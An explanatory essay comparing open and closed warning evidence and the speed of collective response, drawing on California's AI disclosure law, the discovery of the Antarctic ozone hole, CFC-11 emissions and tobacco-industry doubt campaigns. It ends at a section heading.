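# Open and closed warning evidence and the speed of collective response

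## What warning evidence is and how the speed of a response is measured

Warning evidence is data or findings that indicate a serious harm before most of it has happened, such as measurements of a thinning ozone layer, a cluster of unexplained fevers in a district hospital, or a bank's internal record of its losses. Sometimes anyone can examine the evidence. At other times a company, a ministry or a few institutions hold it, and everyone else learns of the danger when the holders disclose it or when the harm arrives. People who study epidemics, financial crises and environmental damage disagree about which arrangement leads to faster action. The disagreement now extends to AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress becomes much faster, chiefly because AI does the research that improves AI. AI companies hold much of the data that would reveal a takeoff.

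### Open, closed and in between

Warning evidence is open when outsiders can see and check it, including the data behind the conclusion, and closed when a firm, a government or a small group of institutions keeps it private.

Checking evidence takes more than access to it. In the Royal Society's *Exploiting data revolution is key to scientific and economic progress*, a notice from Britain's national academy of science, Professor Boulton asked for evidence that is "accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable". A firm that posts ten thousand unlabelled spreadsheets has met the first condition but probably none of the others. A member of the group behind the Society's study wrote in *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a post on the British government's data blog, that bulk release does not usually make data fit for scrutiny, and that preparing them properly costs between 1 and 10%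 of research funding.

Many real arrangements fall between open and closed, such as when a holder publishes everything, but late. The US Federal Reserve lends to banks that need cash quickly through a facility called the discount window. Its *Quarterly Transaction Data* list each loan about two years afterwards, with the borrower's name, the interest rate and the collateral. That is too late to help depositors, though historians and legislators can still use the information. Even the delayed release may discourage banks from borrowing. Borrowing was confidential until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and according to *Federal Reserve's Discount Window*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, three-quarters of the banks in a survey said that the disclosures discouraged them from borrowing. These survey answers are weaker evidence than a count of the loans banks passed up.

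A holder can also publish on time but redact parts of the evidence. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most computationally expensive AI models, a developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must tell readers what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

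A holder can also publish its conclusions without the data. The same statute requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. The underlying test data can stay inside the company, so a reader who doubts the summary has little to check it against. Other evidence under this law stays closed to the public. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models roughly every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. The state's public-records act does not apply to either kind of report.

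### Why private knowledge may not be enough

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) describes two friends, Agnes and Bertram, who climb a mountain by different routes. They have agreed to go back down to a hut if the weather turns, and otherwise to spend the night on top. Each carries half of the equipment, so ending up in the same place matters most. On the way up, each sees a thunderstorm coming, but neither can tell whether the other has seen it.

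Agnes and Bertram now both have the warning, but neither can tell from it where to go. Bertram can send a text message, but the signal is poor and he cannot be sure it arrived. Agnes can confirm, but then she cannot be sure that her confirmation arrived. Each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt, and Bolander and colleagues prove that no finite number of messages removes it. If the two had been standing side by side when the storm appeared, they would have had common knowledge of it, and the problem would not have arisen. Common knowledge is a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

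Collective action often benefits the people who take part only if enough of them do, while someone who acts alone ends up worse off or achieves nothing. Each person therefore needs to know what the others know as well as what is true. But someone who can act alone, such as a regulator with the power to recall a product, needs only the evidence. Common knowledge also does not help much where each party would rather let the others do the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells David Hume's case of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each could save the other's harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return once her neighbour's crop is in, so she does not help him, and both lose corn even though neither lacks any information.

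People seem to treat public events as common knowledge without working through each layer of belief about others' beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards and a spilled cup of coffee. When the guards stood in the open and saw each other see the spill, 89.5% of participants accepted that one guard could justifiably hold a belief about the other's beliefs 18 layers deep. When the guards saw the spill from separate aisles and could not see each other, 17.5% accepted it. No one should have accepted it in the second case, so some people credit others with far more shared awareness than the facts allow.

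Bolander and colleagues found the same error in a game with money at stake for most players. In the game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They may meet for coffee if both arrive before nine; otherwise both should go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 cannot rule out that the colleague will come at 9:00, and so should go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 cannot rule out that the colleague will come at 8:50 and go to the office for that reason, so they should go to the office too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time. Many of the 802 participants chose coffee anyway, although the penalty for a mismatch was up to 921 times the penalty for a successful meeting. A group whose members have each heard a warning privately may therefore believe that it is ready to act together when it is not.

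Strict common knowledge is too demanding a standard for any real population. *Community by Design* (2025), a paper on social media, follows the usual practice in game theory and uses "*p*-common belief" instead: everyone believes the thing with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone else does, and so on. A televised announcement probably comes close to common knowledge, but a dataset on an obscure server does not, even if it is fully open. Conversely, a minister on the evening news can make a danger common knowledge without releasing any figures. Common knowledge doesn't guarantee a good response, since it can also help depositors run on a bank all at once.

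### Three lags

The response lag is the time from the first available signal to effective action. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), the economist Milton Friedman divided a similar delay into the lags between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. He was writing about government budgets and the money supply, where officials can both notice a slump and respond to it, so he included no stage in which people who know about a problem tell others. That stage can matter a great deal when evidence is closed, so the response lag for warnings is better divided into detection, disclosure and decision lags.

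| Lag | Runs from and to | Openness could shorten it because | Openness could lengthen it because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First signal, to someone recognising it as a warning | More people look at the data and can spot or confirm a pattern | Holders who fear exposure may measure or record less |
| Disclosure | Recognition, to the moment those who must act, or the public, hear of it | Outsiders who can see the data need nobody to tell them | Holders spend time preparing the data, or wait until they can defend them |
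| Decision | Disclosure, to effective action | Common knowledge helps people to act together, and officials cannot plead ignorance | Opponents contest the data in public, or a frightened crowd gets in the way |

None of the three covers the wait between an action and its results, which Friedman thought legal and administrative reform could do little to shorten. He also pointed out that an automatic rule has no recognition lag. In a slump, tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise without anyone first having to agree that there is one.

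Public-health officials come closest to timing all three stages routinely. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* recounts that in July 2021 Frieden and colleagues at Resolve to Save Lives proposed a standard under which health workers would detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the authorities within 1 day of detection, and have the early response in place within 7 days of notification. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the standard to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were 6 days for detection, less than a day for notification, and 8 days for completing seven early response actions, such as starting an investigation and confirming the cause in a laboratory. Only 11 of the 41 events met all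 three targets. The slowest detection took 157 days and the slowest notification took 24.

Telling the authorities was thus usually the quickest stage, though Bochner and colleagues timed notice to a health authority, which is a less demanding standard than notice to the public. Among the bottlenecks they list, low awareness among health workers was the most common obstacle to detection (12 of 41), and failure to report was the most common obstacle to notification (7 of 32). More open data could plausibly help with both. The most common obstacle to response was a shortage of ready resources (9 of 56), which openness alone seems less likely to fix.

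### What a day is worth

A fast response matters more when the harm grows quickly. If a harm doubles every *D* days and the response lag is *L* days, the harm grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D* before anyone stops it.

Two hypothetical harms each affect 1,000 people at the first signal, and the lag is 15 days, the total the 7-1-7 target allows. The first harm doubles every 5 days, so it affects 8,000 people after 15 days. The second doubles every 10 years, so it affects about 1,003.

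Suppose that openness takes five days off the lag. The fast harm then stops at 4,000 people instead of 8,000, and the slow one at about 1,002 instead of 1,003. If public argument adds five days instead, the fast harm reaches 16,000, while the slow one barely changes. Even a full year of argument takes the slow harm only to about 1,072. That delay may be worthwhile if the argument produces a better remedy, but a delay of several decades would not be, since the slow harm grows eightfold in thirty years. A disclosure policy that suits an epidemic may therefore suit a slow pollutant badly, and calling a response "faster" is not useful without giving the harm's growth rate. Real harms do not double forever, and some persist for years after people stop adding to them.

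### Five views, and why cases rarely settle them

Answers to the question of who should hold warning evidence fall into five broad views.

- Open evidence and open scientific debate speed up collective action.
- Public argument slows action down, because those who would lose by it can prolong the dispute.
- Warnings belong first with the people who can act on them, who should have a backstop (money or powers ready to deal with what a disclosure reveals) before the public hears.
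- A trusted assessor, meaning an independent body that sees closed evidence and publishes its conclusions, should judge the warning on everyone's behalf.
- Information is rarely what is missing, and responses wait on money, capacity or political will.

Past crises should help in choosing among these, but failures are better recorded than successes. In *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*, Kennedy (1961) told Central Intelligence Agency staff, "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted." The same is true outside espionage. When a supervisor privately makes a bank raise capital, or an engineer's memo gets a valve replaced, no disaster follows and nobody writes a case study. When a closed warning fails, there may be an inquiry that publishes the memos. A collection of famous cases will therefore make secrecy look worse than it is, and nobody can calculate by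 how much because the quiet successes can't be counted.

Studies that start from known disasters have a related weakness. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which came out in 2001, reviewed a selection of occupational, health and environmental hazards and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. This is a sensible way to study delay, but it cannot show how often equally alarming early signals were followed by no harm. Hindsight also shifts the date from which delay is measured, because once a hazard has proved real, a researcher can find an obscure early paper and treat it as the first signal. Nobody does the same for a harm that never arrived.

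Holders of warning evidence usually choose whether to publish it, and their reasons can distort the comparison between open and closed warnings. They may publish when the remedy is cheap or the findings make them look good, and keep quiet when they fear a panic. If open warnings then get faster responses, it may be because those problems were easier to solve. A rule change that affects many holders at once, like the one for discount-window borrowers in 2010, allows a cleaner comparison, but such changes are rare.

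Hazards also differ in what a response costs and who can make it. A health ministry can send a team to one district on its own authority, while other hazards require dozens of governments to restrain an industry. Even among outbreaks in the same five countries, Bochner and colleagues found that the early response took a median of 3 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers and 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases. Measured speed also depends on how a study defines the start of an outbreak. Bochner and colleagues counted an endemic disease as emerging when cases passed a set level above normal, and a non-endemic one when the first patient developed symptoms. They noted that earlier studies of outbreak timing had no standard definitions and so could not be pooled.

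Incomplete records can make responses look faster than they were. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and 2025, reports medians of 0 days for detection, 0 for notification and 2 for response. Only 58% of the events had complete records, and half of those met all three targets. The events with missing dates may well have gone badly.

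## The view that public evidence speeds action, and the ozone layer

People who want warning evidence made public often argue that when a measurement is private, only its owner's staff can catch a mistake in it or notice what it means. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) applied this argument to the ozone layer in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* Satellite ozone readings are now public in real time. He thinks that if they had been public in the 1980s, many people would have seen at once that something odd was happening over Antarctica, and scientists at ground stations would have reached the right satellite team much earlier.

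Publication should also make it harder for a company to deny a danger. In private, the company has to persuade only itself. Once the data are public, other people can check its arguments and hold it to any promises it made earlier.

Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the 1987 ozone treaty, described the talks to a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. The governments' opening positions looked irreconcilable, and he called an "accepted common body of data and analysis" the prerequisite for a deal. The governments faced the mountaineers' problem from the previous section on a larger scale. A country that cuts production alone loses business and barely helps the atmosphere, so each needs some confidence that the others see the same danger.

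Supporters of openness often point to the ozone layer, and it does support them, though less simply than the usual telling suggests.

### A warning from theory, 1974 to 1985

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and can cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used for decades in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Any chemist could test the reasoning behind this warning, but nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

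Shoppers and consumer-goods companies acted on the public evidence about CFCs and the ozone layer before the federal government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the role of DuPont, then the world's largest CFC maker. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would give up CFC propellants, and other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and federal agencies banned all but essential aerosol uses in 1978.

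Four years from a theory to a national ban is quick, but aerosols were the easy part because other propellants existed and customers could buy a different can. European governments had access to the same research but rejected the American approach, and European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols.

The response then stalled, partly because of published science. After a National Academy of Sciences report predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend controls to other uses. Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the prediction to between 2 and 4%. Public interest had already faded, the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. By 1986, world production was back at the level of the mid-1970s, according to a DuPont position statement that year. Scientists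 were right to publish their revised estimates, but the revisions helped people relax about a real danger.

In March 1985, eleven years after the first warning, over twenty governments signed the Vienna Convention, a treaty on protecting the ozone layer. It provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but set no controls on CFCs, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

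### Who saw the hole, and when

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone since the 1950s from Halley, a station on a floating ice shelf. Its instrument, a Dobson spectrophotometer, compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet light, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The difference gives the amount of ozone overhead in Dobson units. One unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick, so 300 units would make a layer 3 millimetres thick.

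Observers wrote the readings on paper sheets. Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist who joined the Survey in 1977, recalls in the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole* that observers took up to a dozen measurements a day, and that each ozone value took about ten minutes to work out with log tables and a slide rule. Quite a backlog had built up. For an open day at the Survey's Cambridge headquarters, Shanklin planned to reassure visitors by showing that ozone had not changed in a decade, but the figures did not show this. His boss thought it might be a one-off, so Shanklin worked back through the sheets and plotted the lowest springtime value for each year, which fell steadily. By 1984, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* from UKRI, the British research funding agency, the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick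 as in earlier decades.

The Halley data were closed evidence, though nobody was hiding them. The Survey did not send them to the Canadian centre that collected ozone readings from around the world and distributed them in volumes called Redbooks. Even with access, an outsider could have made little of the data sheets until Shanklin and his colleagues had typed them in and written programs to process them.

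NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), both NASA scientists, dispute a popular story about the satellite, which Benedick repeated to the Senate. In that story, computers discarded the low readings as errors, and the Americans found the hole only when they rechecked the data after the British had published. Bhartia worked on the satellite data at the time.

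The processing software compared each reading with 21 standard ozone profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It flagged readings far outside that range because it could not interpret them reliably. Schmidt gives the cut-off as 180 units. Flagging was an ordinary precaution against a failing sensor, and the readings stayed on file. Computers were slow, and the team was running about nine months behind. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team did not process the October 1983 data until June 1984; Schmidt says August. The software flagged many of the readings over Antarctica.

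Bhartia and McPeters write that staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. Joseph Farman, who headed the Halley work, was less flattering in an oral history interview that a reader quoted beneath Schmidt's article. He said the software had flagged about 70% of that October's data and nobody was looking. Neither side is neutral about who missed the problem. But the NASA team submitted a conference abstract on the low values in December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the popular story.

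The team spent the months in between checking its data. It first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, but ruled out a fault. Then it compared the satellite's readings with those from ground stations, as satellite teams usually do. The Redbook had readings from the American station at the South Pole, which scientists trusted. These showed about 300 units, which was normal for spring and roughly twice the satellite's figure. They were wrong because operators had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and the South Pole group withdrew them in 1986. The Halley readings, which would have supported the satellite's, were not in the book.

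Shanklin had in fact written to NASA's Wallops centre in Virginia in October 1983, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, and a different centre ran the satellite instruments. Wallops replied in November that it had passed the letter to a colleague, and there is no record that he contacted the satellite team. That team could not have answered immediately anyway, because it had not yet processed that spring's data. In a comment on Schmidt's article, Shanklin wrote that he had also contacted the centre that arranged satellite comparisons. "Fortunately there was no reply," he added, presumably because the British might have lost credit for the discovery if there had been one. Scientists compete for credit, so even those with no wish to conceal a danger have some reason to keep data private until they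 publish.

A third group had already gone public. Shigeru Chubachi had found unusually low ozone values at the Japanese station Syowa in 1982 and presented them at a conference in Greece in 1984. Another of Schmidt's readers recalled that people there told Chubachi to check the calibration. The results came out in conference proceedings that few people read, so although the evidence was open, hardly anyone knew it existed.

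In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings directly to the NASA team, and this time they matched the satellite data. The team submitted its abstract for a meeting to be held in Prague in August 1985. Around Christmas the British team sent its paper to *Nature*, which published it in May 1985.

If the Halley values had been in the Redbook, the NASA team could have confirmed its readings in the summer of 1984 instead of that autumn, which is a real point for openness. But the public record the team had was faulty, and because scientists trusted the South Pole station, they gave its bad readings more weight than good ones from space. A single open dataset can delay a correct warning if nobody can see how its owners produced the numbers. A second, independent set of measurements solved the problem.

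The delay from secrecy and muddle was also short compared with the others. Sharing the data would have saved several months in 1984. Processing the Halley sheets promptly might have saved several years, since ozone began to decline in the late 1970s, but that would have required more staff and better computers as well as a policy of publishing.

### Whether the discovery brought the treaty forward

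NERC, the British research council that funds the Antarctic Survey, estimates in *Ozone hole* (2023) that finding the hole would have taken 5 to 10 years longer without its science, which would have delayed the treaty. NERC values the earlier agreement at about £1.3 billion a year to Britain and credits it with preventing almost 300 British deaths from skin cancer each year.

These figures come from Deloitte's *A report on the economic and social impact of selected NERC-funded research* (2015), which NERC commissioned. The consultants took the range of 5 to 10 years from talks with the Antarctic Survey itself, and they state that they did not validate the evidence they received. They had no study of a late treaty, so they estimated the yearly harm in a world with no treaty and counted five or ten years of it. This overstates the loss from a late treaty in any one year, but it leaves out the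 harm that the delay would have caused for decades afterward, because CFCs linger in the atmosphere. The total could therefore be too high or too low.

The figure of 5 to 10 years is harder to defend. NASA scientists had already submitted their abstract when the British paper came out, and three months later, in Prague in August 1985, they showed a satellite map of low ozone across Antarctica. Schmidt argues that if Farman's group had not reported the hole, NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have done so, with much the same effect on the negotiations.

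The British paper drew on a longer ozone record than the satellite team had. Some scientists blamed the sunspot cycle for the loss, and others blamed rising air that was poor in ozone. Shanklin points out that the Halley record covered more than one solar cycle, which should have ruled out the sunspot explanation, while the satellite record was too short to do so. The paper also compared the fall in ozone with the rise in CFCs. Without it, the argument about causes might have lasted longer. A delay of a year or so seems plausible, but one of five to ten years seems implausible.

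It is also unclear how much the hole influenced the negotiators. Benedick told the Senate that during the talks most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had natural causes, and that the case for controls rested on computer projections for the whole globe. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out CFCs predate the discovery, and think it arguably had no direct influence on the signing. Maxwell and Briscoe disagree, arguing that the hole broke a political stalemate while scientists were still debating its cause, because a "hole" frightened the public in a way that a declining trend could not have.

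At a meeting in Austria in August 1985, Rowland borrowed a copy of the NASA map and passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it that November. Few newspaper readers would have looked at a table of Dobson values. After the map appeared, politicians could assume that voters and other politicians had also heard of the hole. This brought them much closer to common knowledge than a paper in *Nature* could.

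Formal talks began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It committed industrial countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Governments signed it 28 months after the Halley paper, which was fast for a treaty that threatened a billion-dollar industry, but 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

### Eleven days in March 1988

When countries signed the Montreal Protocol, nobody had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss or that ozone was thinning anywhere else. An expedition using aircraft, balloons and satellites was in Antarctica while the diplomats finished in Montreal. About two weeks after the signing, its preliminary results showed high chlorine levels and the deepest seasonal ozone loss up to that time.

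On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had set up with other agencies, reported on ozone worldwide. The panel reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data instead of reviewing published papers. It found that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986, and by 2.3 to 6.2% in winter. The winter losses were on average larger than the models had predicted. The panel also concluded that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that human-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone loss in Antarctica.

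The same reanalysis also corrected an overstated warning. Earlier reports based on the archived satellite data had put the decline in global ozone at about 1% a year. The panel found these trends "erroneously large" because analysts had made unjustified assumptions about how fast a plate on the instruments was wearing out. Access to the underlying data thus allowed the panel to confirm one warning and correct another.

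In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". In February 1988 three US senators asked it to keep that promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter of 4 March, writing that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company). Eleven days later the panel reported. Its only industry member, the DuPont scientist Mack McFarland, went back to the company and recommended ending almost all production. In a statement dated 24 March, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

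The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, cited the panel when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to alternatives.

This is one of the best examples of published evidence making denial harder. The company had put its condition in writing 13 years earlier, and anyone could see that the panel's findings met it.

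### Whether substitutes and profits did the work

Commercial interest is another explanation for DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. By the 1980s CFCs were a poor business. Prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, American factories had spare capacity, and US makers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while their European rivals kept selling. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only large firms with strong research departments could make them. Refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so buyers would barely notice the increase. But customers would have no reason to switch without a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont made its real decision in 1986, when it backed international limits, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up a change already under way. A manager at the British producer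 ICI said much the same at the time.

Fewer than half a dozen large CFC producers mattered, so governments had few companies to persuade. The American government also had its own reasons to act. The EPA found in 1980 that CFCs endangered the public, and the environmental group NRDC sued the agency for not acting on the finding. According to NRDC's account, *Clean Air Warrior*, the lawsuit ended in a deadline for deciding on domestic rules. Officials knew that without a treaty, restrictions might apply only to American firms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued from government cost estimates that the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone.

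All this largely explains which side DuPont ended up on, but it explains less about when the company moved. DuPont had spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), and had published its findings in 1980. Then the predicted ozone losses shrank, the pressure eased, and DuPont stopped the research. The chemistry was much the same in 1986, when the company revived the programme. By then Antarctic ozone was in the news, and McFarland and a colleague had run calculations with assumptions close to those in a published World Meteorological Organization report and found that growing production would cause significant losses. DuPont's commercial interests were also the same on 24 March 1988 as on 4 March. The evidence had changed, along with the company's estimate of how regulators would respond to it.

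The substitutes were also less ready than the objection implies. Days after DuPont's announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that replacements for the main refrigerants were at least five years away and still had to pass safety tests. A promising solvent had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont was betting that it could solve the problem before its competitors. Instead of waiting, some customers in the electronics industry switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

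Europe is harder for supporters of openness to explain, because public evidence did not produce the same response from governments whose industries stood to lose. European governments had access to the same papers but defended their CFC producers for as long as they could. Benedick recalled coming across an official European Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker.

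Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects explanations based solely on a chemical firm's search for profits or solely on scientific consensus. That seems right. Before there were substitutes and firms that could profit from them, the evidence had led to an aerosol ban and a research treaty. DuPont had also abandoned a research programme on substitutes when the evidence was not pressing. Open evidence appears to have sped up the response most where someone powerful could already afford to act, which is harder to achieve with climate change.

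### Catching a breach: CFC-11

The Protocol later provided a test in which most other conditions stayed fixed. The rules were in force, substitutes were on the market, and countries had reported the end of CFC production by 2010. Scientists kept sampling the air and publishing their results. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, accounts for about a quarter of the human-made chlorine that reaches the stratosphere.

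In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, when they should have been falling. The first unexpected readings came from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. According to Popular Science's *The ozone hole is both an environmental success story*, stations in Greenland, American Samoa and Antarctica confirmed them, and scientists ran atmospheric models backwards to trace the gas to East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a small campaign group in London, then sent people to China, where they found foam makers using illegally produced CFC-11.

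In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The source of the rest was uncertain, partly because monitoring stations cover only some of the world's industrial regions. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level. Shanklin credits the Chinese government, which he says acted after scientists traced the source, and the timing is consistent with this.

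In this case, the CFC-11 emissions went undetected for about five or six years. Once the finding was public, they fell within about a year, whereas the original treaty came 13 years after the theory that CFCs damage ozone. Countries that had joined the treaty could hardly dispute that making CFC-11 was an offence, and one government had the power to stop much of it. Air samples also provided a check that did not depend on countries' own reports, but identifying the factories required people to visit the sites.

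Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit the treaty with setting the ozone layer on course to recover. But the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that in 2006 scientists expected ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine to return to their pre-1980 level in 2049, and by 2022 they expected it in 2066. Part of the delay comes from leaks from old equipment and from factories that use ozone-depleting chemicals to make other chemicals. Monitoring revealed these emissions too, but most of them are legal, so governments cannot end them by enforcing existing rules, as China could with CFC-11, and would have to negotiate new ones.

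## The view that public argument slows action, with smoking and climate change

European governments read the same ozone research as the Americans and went on defending their CFC makers. People who think public argument slows action would expect this. A published warning also reaches the companies that would lose money if governments acted on it, and those companies can pay to keep the argument going.

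Manufacturers have the easier task in a public argument, because an agency that wants to restrict a product must show that it does harm, while the maker need only persuade people that the question is still open. Honest scientists unintentionally help the maker by publishing their margins of error and arguing over details. A chapter on tobacco in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* adds that sponsoring, publishing and criticising research all cost money, so industry is likely to do more of these than public-health groups.

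Politicians add to the delay when they wait for scientists to agree. Scientists seldom agree on everything, so a minister who doesn't want to upset an industry can call for more study at almost any time and sound responsible.

People's views of evidence can also become a sign of party loyalty. One voter's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on climate policy, but a voter who disagrees with friends about it may lose those friends. Once party leaders have taken opposite sides, people have some reason to interpret each new finding as their own side does, and publishing more findings may not bring them closer to agreement. This part of the argument fits the American debate over climate change better than it fits smoking, where the companies appealed to smokers' wish not to quit.

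Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke, and carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after people emit it. Harms that grow this slowly leave time for a year or two of argument, but by the time the damage is clear enough to end the argument, much more is already bound to follow.

### How the tobacco companies manufactured doubt

*The science of spin*, a review of these tactics, uses the term "manufactured doubt" for deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, and gives examples from asbestos, opioids and American football. According to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway hold that other industries copied the method from tobacco. Historians can study the tobacco companies closely because lawsuits and leaks made their files public. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California,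 San Francisco, holds 14 million of their documents.

In its brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the US Department of Justice gave a compact account of the scheme and asked the Supreme Court to leave in place a 2006 racketeering judgment against the companies. The government was a party to the case, but it was summarising what a judge had found after a nine-month trial. The companies' lawyer told the appeals court that the companies disagreed with the findings of fact but had not challenged any of them.

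The cigarette companies began by agreeing not to compete on safety. Researchers published solid evidence of the risks of smoking in 1950, and by 1953 the popular press was spreading it. On 14 December that year, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of almost every major American cigarette maker met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. Without this agreement, one company might have profited from admitting the danger, as DuPont later hoped to profit from replacing CFCs.

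The tobacco companies next decided to fund science instead of attacking it. John Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, persuaded them that this would work better, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. It said that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed, which the companies promised to fund. They held this position for more than forty years. Few people will object to a call for more research, and the companies never had to say how much would be enough.

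Tobacco company lawyers directed some of the research projects and chose them to give favourable results. The companies then cited the results as the work of disinterested scientists without mentioning who had paid. Other organisations hid their ties to the industry entirely. Indoor Air International called itself a learned society devoted to air quality, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco funded it, and the industry's law firm ran it and handled the bills.

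The Tobacco Institute, the industry's public voice, spent more than $600 million from the companies over four decades to spread the industry's message. Its staff only needed to create doubt about the harm of smoking, not convince anyone that it was safe. A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains the line "Doubt is our product" and recommends doubt as the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations at the Institute, described the previous twenty years as a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the memo from the government's complaint. A senior Philip Morris executive later said that the doubt gave smokers a "psychological crutch".

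Finally, the companies slowed down officials. When the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the risks of second-hand smoke, Philip Morris designed what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy of political and administrative obstruction, and the congressman Thomas Bliley helped to carry it out. According to Landman and Glantz (2009), this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. This is a rare measurement of the delay caused by a doubt campaign. It covers a single report, so the campaign as a whole probably caused a good deal more delay.

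### Whether openness or secrecy caused the delay

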